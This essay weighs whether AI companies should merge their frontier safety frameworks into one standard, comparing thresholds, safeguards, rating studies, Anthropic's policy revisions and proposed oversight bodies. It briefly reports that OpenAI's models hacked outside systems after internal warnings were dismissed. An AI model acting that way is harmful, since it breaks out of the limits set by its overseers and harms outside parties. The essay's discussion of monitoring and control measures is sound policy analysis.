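# Should AI labs harmonize their frontier safety frameworks into one industry standard?

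## What have AI companies already agreed to put in their safety frameworks?

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI company explains how it will test its most capable models for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. These dangers include a model's ability to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon or to break into well-defended computer networks unaided. Anthropic published the first such policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI then wrote a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework, and by the end of 2025 twelve companies had published similar policies.

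Each company wrote its own safety framework. It chose which dangers to look for, how much danger would be too much, and which precautions to take in response, so the same word can mean different things in two frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since asked for common rules, though they have different rules in mind. Whether the whole industry should adopt one standard depends partly on how much the companies already agree on.

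### How an if-then commitment works

Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, which *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes in detail. An if-then commitment is a promise of the form "if a model can do X, then we will have safeguard Y in place or stop". X is a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability. Y is any measure that limits the risk, such as blocking dangerous requests or protecting the model from theft.

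Karnofsky gives the example of a model that could advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. This person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. A company bound by the commitment could offer the model only in ways that reliably prevented even a determined user from getting such advice. It would also have to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them, because anyone who has the weights can remove the model's refusals. A company that couldn't meet both requirements couldn't release or keep the model, so in practice it would have to pause development when the first warning signs appeared.

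Testing whether a model has reached the threshold is harder than defining it. The ideal experiment would ask novices to build a real weapon with the model's help, but nobody can run it. Companies mostly use easier tests, such as biology questions, and reason that a model that fails these would also fail the harder one. If a model passes, they still don't know whether it has reached the threshold. Two companies with identically worded thresholds could therefore choose different tests and reach opposite conclusions about similar models.

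Karnofsky thought the practice could spread for several reasons. People who expect dangerous models soon and people who never expect them can both sign, because the second group would expect to do little beyond testing. A commitment gives test designers a target and helps a company see which protections to start building years ahead. If companies may sell only well-protected models, they also have a commercial reason to get good at protection. He expected a year or two of voluntary experiment, then formal standards and outside audits, and then regulation, perhaps from late 2026. He did not expect voluntary promises to hold for long against large commercial opportunities, and he accepted that early versions might release a company from its promise if a less careful rival was close to overtaking it. Karnofsky was an advocate with a stake in the idea, which he had helped to develop in 2023.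 He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president, through whom he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

OpenAI acted on a commitment of this type in 2026. In August it said that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. It paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On September 1, the company confirmed the rating, its first at that level, in *Path to Astra* and said that the model required stronger safeguards. So the commitment had some effect. But a company can revise a voluntary threshold just as it starts to restrict the company's work. OpenAI had also announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, because models were reaching thresholds that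 it had mostly written in 2023.

### What the Seoul commitments asked for

In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to assess their models' risks throughout the life cycle, including "as appropriate, before and during training". *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) examines what that phrase means. The companies also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and take advice from trusted parties, including their home governments where appropriate. They agreed to describe the safeguards that would keep risk below those thresholds and the steps they would take if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model at all. The signatories had until the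 next summit, in France in early 2025, to publish their frameworks.

The agreement uses Karnofsky's if-then form but leaves the details open. The signatories agreed to have thresholds and safeguards, but not on any particular threshold or on how strong the safeguards should be.

METR, a nonprofit that studies how to evaluate AI models and helped invent these policies, tracks them in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two were IBM, which had summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks.

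Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before the pledge, so it can be credited with at most nine of the twelve, all from the 17 other signatories. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed, had published no framework, which is some evidence that the pledge mattered to those nine. Yet the companies willing to sign were probably the ones most willing to publish anyway, and during 2025 the European Union and California were also moving toward requiring such documents. The other eight signatories did nothing that METR would count. Most likely, the pledge gave a date and a rough outline to companies that were already partly persuaded, and had little effect on the rest.

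### Three degrees of harmonization

People who call for harmonized frameworks often want different things. The least demanding version is for companies to address the same topics and report on them in the same format. OpenAI seems to want roughly this in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which proposes "harmonized frameworks for frontier lab transparency and accountability".

Deeper harmonization adds common thresholds and tests, so that a model considered dangerous at one company would be considered dangerous at the others. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) was an early attempt at a shared list, with six candidate capabilities. The deepest harmonization adds common safeguards, so that every company must apply the same protections once a model crosses a given threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes a table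 that pairs each threshold with the protections Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should have.

The Seoul commitments stop at common topics, and even there they prescribe no format.

### How alike the twelve frameworks are

The companies' frameworks now cover fairly similar topics. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reviews all twelve frameworks and records which of nine elements each one contains.

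| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | none |
| Oversight of how the company applies the policy | 12 | none |
| Procedure for updating the policy | 12 | none |
| Protection against model theft | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
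| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full elicitation of capabilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

Full elicitation, in the last row, means that testers work hard to get the best performance out of a model, so that weak testing does not make a dangerous model look harmless. Six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Every company except Cohere also lists chemical or biological weapons as a danger in some form, and most list cyberattacks. The companies agree less on more speculative risks. For example, Google DeepMind has a threshold for models that manipulate people's beliefs, while Meta treats automated AI research as something that could worsen other dangers and gives it no threshold of its own.

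These counts show whether a framework includes an element, but not how strong that element is. For example, METR lists xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds. xAI's threshold for biology and chemistry was that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal test. This measures how often the model's safeguards make it refuse, whereas other companies' thresholds are based on how much a model could help someone who got past its safeguards.

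The counts are also out of date. METR lists five new versions from Anthropic alone since December 2025, from v3.0 in February 2026 to v3.4 in July. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from an AI-risk advocacy group, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks by June 2026. It also found that all of these except xAI had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. Those four are half of the eight companies that METR credits with conditions for halting development, so that row of the table is probably the least reliable today.

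### The same danger in three wordings

Biological weapons are a good test of how closely the companies agree, because almost every company has thought about them. The table shows the comparable threshold at three companies. OpenAI's comes from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Microsoft's from text METR quoted in December 2025, and Anthropic's from version 3.4 of its policy.

| | OpenAI ("High") | Microsoft ("High") | Anthropic ("Non-novel" weapons) |
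|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | A person with, for example, a STEM education; or a PhD-level expert | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a STEM degree |
| Help with what | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Developing and delivering a known threat; for the expert, a novel one | Making or obtaining, and deploying, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe |
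| Compared with what | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 | No baseline given at this level | No baseline given |
| What follows | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk before release, and security controls during development | The rating informs decisions about safeguards and release | Protections at least as strong as the company's existing ones |

The three companies agree most closely on who might misuse their models. All three are concerned about someone with roughly an undergraduate science education who wants to make a known type of weapon. A committee could probably agree on a single wording for this quickly.

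The baseline is a harder problem, because companies use different ones and the same model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. OpenAI compares its model with a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind compares its model with a world without generative AI. Amazon uses other publicly available research and tools, which get better every year. If those tools include rival AI models, a company using this baseline could release something quite dangerous and still report little added help, because the public can already get similar help elsewhere.

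The risk labels are also misleading, because companies define them differently. Microsoft rates a model "Critical" if it makes a known weapon significantly easier for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver. OpenAI reserves "Critical" for a model that lets an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or that can carry out the whole engineering process without human help. A model that put a known weapon within reach of untrained people could therefore be Critical at Microsoft and only High at OpenAI. This matters because a Critical rating at OpenAI triggers safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

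The frameworks differ most on what a company must then do. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk and judges for itself whether they do. Anthropic lists specific measures, including automated filters on requests, controls on who may bypass them, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them. It separately recommends that companies across the industry make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. For the more serious case of novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry reach roughly the fourth security level on a scale devised by the research organization RAND. Its own plan for that case does not include that level. The company promises instead to extend its existing kind of protection to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to such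 weapons, and recommend ways for policymakers to detect and respond to those threats early. Anthropic separated its own plans from its industry recommendations in its February 2026 revision, saying it could not commit to the recommendations unilaterally. Common thresholds for this danger look attainable once someone settles the baseline, but there are no common safeguards, and Anthropic's own plans differ from what it recommends for the industry.

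### What outside raters have found

Several groups grade the frameworks, each based on its view of what a good framework would contain. In the most detailed assessment, Stelling and colleagues, of the research group SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governing the process. The researchers scored each company from 0 to 100% on each criterion, with quotations and reasons. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

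The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33% and G42 at 24%, while Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. They assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, so its score does not cover the 2026 revisions.

The researchers calculate that a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. On governance, which includes audits and who has the authority to decide, the best provisions together would score 75%, against a median of 20%. On risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds and saying how much risk is acceptable, they would score only 39%. A standard assembled from today's best provisions would therefore improve governance a good deal but leave thresholds, the part that most needs common wording, still poor. The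 researchers checked only whether a company promises a process, and could not judge whether the process is any good or whether the company follows it. They point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the published test results that its framework had promised.

For the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, only one group of which covers safety frameworks, and each expert chose the weights. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For their frameworks alone, the three leaders had all received a C+ in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Those grades diverged slightly in the July index, where Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google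 DeepMind a C.

Public ratings might push the companies toward a common standard. Stelling and colleagues think that companies respond to public grades, especially where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. The institute tells OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, in almost the same words, to make their thresholds measurable, and tells Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. But the raters use different criteria. SaferAI puts Meta a point above Google DeepMind because Meta's written commitments are more explicit, while the institute, which also looks at conduct and research, ranks Google DeepMind higher.

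The raters' criteria also assume that a company can specify its tests and safeguards in advance, as a nuclear operator would, and the companies dispute this. SaferAI rewards companies for doing so. But nuclear operators and airlines learned what to specify over decades, partly from accidents, and Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Anthropic now argues that nobody can yet say in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough, and it has built its recommendations around case-by-case arguments for safety. Although Anthropic has moved away from something that SaferAI's scoring rewards, it is at the top of both rankings and its grade from the institute went up.

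Legal duties seem to have done more than grades to change which topics the companies cover. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit California's new AI law and the EU Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. It has sections on harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are on the EU Code's list of dangers but are not among the three categories that OpenAI tracks in its Preparedness Framework.

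## Would one standard raise safety or lower it?

Safeguards take money and time, so a company that adopts them alone may fall behind rivals that don't. This is the main argument for a common standard, and Anthropic makes it in the introduction to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet. OpenAI has also called for "collective action among frontier labs", backed by government measures. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes a proposal by the company's leaders for a series of shared thresholds at which developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate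 before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not said where the threshold should be.

The cost of acting alone depends on the safeguard. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it reported that it had implemented its current protections, ASL-3, alone at reasonable cost. OpenAI's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The most demanding safeguard is security against the most capable state hackers, which RAND has called "currently not possible" and thinks would probably require help from national security agencies.

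Short delays may cost little. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). But one day's share price is little evidence of what a pause of a year or more would cost. The argument for acting together is strongest for the most expensive protections.

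A common standard would also let outsiders compare companies. In 2024, *Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed that a government body or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, should develop standardized risk thresholds. The need has probably grown since then. Anthropic now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models are safe, and it concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

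### How Anthropic's promises came to depend on its rivals

A competitor-conditional clause makes a company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. Anthropic has had one from the start, but it was once very narrow. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training whenever its models outgrew its safety measures, and to manage its finances so it could afford to pause. It made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as when a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. Anthropic would loosen its rules only after consulting governments. It also refused to count rivals' models in the baseline for judging its own, to avoid a "race to the bottom".

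The second version, from October 2024, broadened the exception. Under the wording in version 2.2, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk, an argument close to one it had rejected in 2023. If it lowered its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

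Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from February 2026, dropped the language that implied Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It also moved stronger safeguards, including the fourth RAND security level, into recommendations for the whole industry. The most detailed outside assessment is *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for GovAI, an AI governance research organization. They point out that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The new version did not remove any protection already in place, and in April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

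The new policy does make it harder for Anthropic to quietly use its rivals as an excuse. If a decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the decision needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that helps oversee the company. When Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high, it must also publish how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

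### What Anthropic will do if rivals match it

An appendix to version 3.4, of July 2026, sets out three situations in which competitors' behavior changes what Anthropic must do.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
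| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

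A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is automating the research. For models below that level, only the third promise applies.

If rivals match Anthropic's recommendations, Anthropic promises to keep up with them and to stop work if it must. But one careless competitor with a highly capable model releases it from that promise, and so does a lack of evidence. Anthropic admits that it often won't be able to tell which situation it is in. A common standard with outside checks could supply much of the missing evidence. Without one, companies with clauses like this could each wait for proof that the others have acted.

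OpenAI's clause does the opposite, letting the company lower its safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. In September 2026 OpenAI was still using its April 2025 framework but had begun to rewrite it.

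Google DeepMind's condition was vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its framework, the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, but it did not say what would count as similar.

These clauses strengthen the case for a common minimum. If OpenAI only has to stay somewhat safer than a careless rival, the rival's standards affect how far OpenAI's can fall. A minimum that covered both companies would limit the fall.

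### Why Karnofsky wanted the change

Karnofsky, who helped invent these policies, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. His own account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky 2026), presents the rewrite mainly as a correction of design flaws. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. People understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers by then. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this without pausing development, perhaps for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

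Karnofsky also thought that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgment of its own models. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, it would have to slow down or pause, losing a great deal for what he saw as little public benefit. Staff therefore felt enormous pressure to conclude that the model had not crossed it. Karnofsky does not think they made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure. A common standard could create the same problem. The more a company stands to lose by reporting a dangerous capability, the more reason it has not to find one, so a strict standard would need testers who don't share the loss.

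His third reason is that he expects companies to spend a long time unable to show whether a risk is low or high. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a randomized controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky argues that a company that paused alone during such a period would look alarmist, and that its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but thinks nobody can yet specify those circumstances well enough to promise a pause.

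Anthropic's official explanation describes a collective action problem, but Karnofsky writes that he does not think of the race as a coordination problem and that it does not fit the "prisoner's dilemma". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by abandoning restraint, but both would prefer joint restraint to none, so an enforceable agreement leaves both better off. Karnofsky believes that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, but that would be true in a prisoner's dilemma too. If those companies would also refuse to slow down together, a voluntary standard could not include them, and only a law could.

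### A template for regulation

Anthropic always hoped that policies like its own would become voluntary industry standards or inform laws. According to Karnofsky, policymakers will more readily require what companies already do, because they care a great deal about whether a safety practice is feasible without slowing the industry. This approach has had some success, in that other companies followed Anthropic with frameworks of their own, some built filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons, and several governments now require frameworks of some kind. But Karnofsky concedes that no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause.

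I think this exposes a weakness in the argument.

The practices that spread by example are mostly cheap ones, for which companies least need a common rule. No company yet uses the most expensive protections, so governments have no example of them to copy.

Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic believes the problem is collective and existing regulation is insufficient, it should push harder for binding rules. In early 2026 they judged that its efforts fell short of this, although they acknowledged that the political climate was difficult. They still came to see the new policy more favorably than they had at first, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause and preferred honesty about that to a promise it would not keep.

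Anthropic has since asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the most advanced development. This answers much of the criticism about what Anthropic asks for, but it is only an early outline and doesn't show how hard the company will work to get such a law passed.

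Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises. The Future of Life Institute later found weaker pause pledges at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. But OpenAI had published its weaker pledge ten months before Anthropic's version 3.0, so Anthropic's revision can't explain all three.

### The risk of a weak agreement

If every company must agree to a voluntary standard, the least willing one decides how strict it is. SaferAI's scores for the companies varied widely, and a standard that the lowest scorer already meets would add no safety.

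Even the best current practice may be a poor target. Amodei argues that companies can pull each other upward in a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's "top" is still "woefully inadequate", and that by competing to lead, Anthropic also encourages others to race toward superintelligence. He adds that candidates may name a practice to show that they fit Anthropic's culture, which would mislead other companies about its importance.

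The usual reply is that a standard can be a floor that companies may exceed. Amodei takes a similar view of federal legislation, which he wants to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. The main benefit of agreeing on a floor is that it could be higher than what the least willing company does today, because a company may accept a burdensome safeguard once its rivals must adopt it too.

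A minimum standard can still become the most that companies do if they treat compliance as proof that they have done enough. Amodei's proposal guards against this by keeping companies liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. A voluntary standard would need a similar rule, or some other reason for careful companies to stay above the minimum.

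### The risk of fixing methods too early

Williams and Freund argue that the industry should not settle on one approach too early, because safety frameworks need to change as capabilities and risks grow. Karnofsky makes a similar case against fixed lists of safeguards. He thinks such lists suit the ASL-3 protections better than the protections for more capable models, where people know much less about what to require.

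Anthropic's record supports the concern that a single standard could lock in flawed rules. In 2023 it promised to test its models every three months and to leave a sixfold safety margin, measured in effective computing power, between the level that triggered a warning and the level that posed the danger. By October 2024 it had changed the interval to six months, because frequent testing left teams too little time to improve the tests. It had also dropped the margin, because its methods could not reliably establish it. It has revised its threshold for automated AI research three times in 2026. If the industry had adopted the 2023 policy as its standard, every company might have had to follow rules that Anthropic abandoned within 13 months.

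A standard can also misdirect effort. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic neglected more routine security because it focused on preventing theft of its model weights, including by limiting how fast data can leave its network. If a standard had set the same priority for every company, they could all have had the same gap.

These objections apply mainly to standards that prescribe particular tests and safeguards. Karnofsky himself favors a system inspired by the US Food and Drug Administration, in which developers would have to address certain topics but could choose how to show that the risk was low. This would leave room to experiment, but someone would still have to decide which arguments were good enough. OpenAI proposes agreeing on some safeguards now and strengthening them with experience. That would work only if the body in charge could revise the standard about as quickly as Anthropic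 revises its policy.

### Three developers and one test

Another argument for letting companies differ is that different tests will not all fail at once. Suppose that three developers have models with the same danger, and that each developer's test misses it 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, all three tests catch the danger with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%, so at least one developer misses it 48.8% of the time. All three miss it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

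| Arrangement | At least one developer misses the danger | All three miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer uses a different test | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| All use one test, which fails for all of them together | 20% | 20% |
| Each developer runs all three tests and acts on any warning | 0.8% | 0.8% |

If a single unsafe release is enough for disaster, separate tests are worse than a shared one, because any of the three could miss the danger. The shared test could be considerably less accurate than each separate test and still be safer, as long as it missed the danger less than 48.8% of the time. Separate tests are better if the world could cope with one unsafe model but not three, or if one developer's warning would make the others stop. If each unsafe release does the same amount of harm, the average harm is the same either way, because the average number of misses is 0.6 in both cases.

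The third arrangement does much better than either of the others, assuming that the three tests fail independently and that a test that misses the danger in one model also misses it in the others. Companies would have to share their tests, which a common standard could require. But more tests mean more false alarms. If each test wrongly flagged a harmless model 10% of the time, at least one of three independent tests would do so 27.1% of the time.

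Real tests would fall somewhere between the first two rows, because companies already use similar methods and would share some blind spots. The calculation also treats the 20% as fixed, but developers might train their models to do well on a single well-known test, making it less reliable over time. It also leaves out what researchers could learn from conflicting results, which a single shared test can't produce. If the danger were real, three independent tests would disagree 48% of the time, and each disagreement would give researchers a reason to find out which test was wrong. To benefit from this, companies would have to share their results and describe the danger in the same terms, so that they could tell when their tests disagreed.

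## Who could write the standard, and would competition law allow it?

AI companies could write shared terms for describing dangers through an organization they control. A formal standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), or a government agency could write them instead.

| | Companies | Formal standards bodies | Government agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Highest, because they run the tests and build the safeguards | Strong on auditing and risk management, but dependent on company experts for frontier models | Strong in the few institutes that test models |
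| Speed | Months | About three years for an international standard | Months for guidance, often years for binding rules |
| Independence | Low | Moderate: national bodies vote, but industry supplies many of the experts | Higher, though agencies answer to politicians and often need the companies' cooperation |
| Power to enforce | Only what members accept | None, unless a law or contract requires the standard | Strong, if a legislature grants it |

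### What the companies have written so far

The Frontier Model Forum has done the most work on a shared text. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the industry group in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The group can work fast. Its *Publications* page lists four technical reports published between April and August 2025, on capability assessments, thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment.

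In its introduction to the series, the Frontier Model Forum divides a framework into five parts: identifying risks, setting thresholds, testing models, applying safeguards, and governance, which includes outside assessment. It recommends using several layers of safeguards and testing whether they hold up against sophisticated attackers.

This outline describes processes. A company needs a way to set thresholds, but it chooses its own thresholds, tests and safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that companies still apply their frameworks in significantly different ways. It presents its *Frontier Capability Assessments* as a snapshot of emerging practice across the field, and its earlier brief, *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, called the measurement of AI safety relatively immature. That is a fair reason for caution, but the caution also means that a member can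 follow the Forum's advice and keep its existing thresholds.

The Frontier Model Forum does want to go further. Its goals include standardized evaluation protocols and reporting requirements, according to its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream*. The Forum argues that harmonization would clarify what counts as adequate safety and let outsiders compare companies' assurances.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

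Three of the Forum's members are planning a body with a larger role. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US organization, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027.

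*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposed body that would write common rules for pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors. The name is tentative, and in late September the Authority was still only a plan. The companies had not said how it would enforce its rules.

They based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Federal law gives it this power. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, reviews FINRA's rules. Stan reports that the AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration.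 Without a law behind it, the AI companies' Authority could expel a member but could not stop it from selling its models, and a company that disliked a ruling could leave.

The plan also leaves open who would take part. The three planners do not include Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI or any Chinese developer. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said he supported guardrails but objected to who would write them. Gomez has a stake in this, since Cohere had the weakest framework in SaferAI's ratings and would probably have to change more than the planners would under a strict standard. His objection still matters, because the planners could write rules that suit their own methods.

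OpenAI's policy chief answers part of this criticism in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He writes that industry standards would complement mandatory federal rules, not replace them, and he wants those rules to cover only the handful of well-resourced companies that build the most capable models. Smaller companies would then avoid the cost, but they might still have no vote on a standard that their customers come to expect.

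### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement with President Trump, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It has four layers of controls:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend)
- oversight staff with enough authority to make sure that models do not hack into other systems
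- evaluation by outside parties
- an independent committee of the board that reviews reports on the company's controls

The accord brings in Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which are outside the planned Authority, but the companies agreed on very little detail. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump himself called the commitments "morally binding". The six companies harmonized some topics but no thresholds. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes a vague reference to future laws or regulations, which leaves room for something stricter. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as an achievement in itself.

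Critics doubt that companies will police themselves while competing with each other. Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in how the companies compete would reduce the danger. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models hacked outside systems. The accord's board committees might have caught the dismissal if the warnings had reached them.

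The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is among the accord's defenders. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation, though one that leaves questions unanswered. The best argument for self-regulation is that the companies know their models best and can change a voluntary rule within weeks if it turns out to be wrong. That is a good reason to let them draft a standard, but it does much less to justify letting them judge their own compliance.

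### What a formal standards body would add

ISO and its partner for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), write standards through national members. Someone proposes a project, and the members of the relevant committee vote on whether to start it. Experts write a draft, the committee comments on it, and the national members then vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process usually takes about three years.

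ISO and IEC already have a joint committee on AI, which produced ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organization, in December 2023. An auditor can certify that a company follows it. But the standard covers how the company manages risk in general and has no threshold for a model that could help build a biological weapon.

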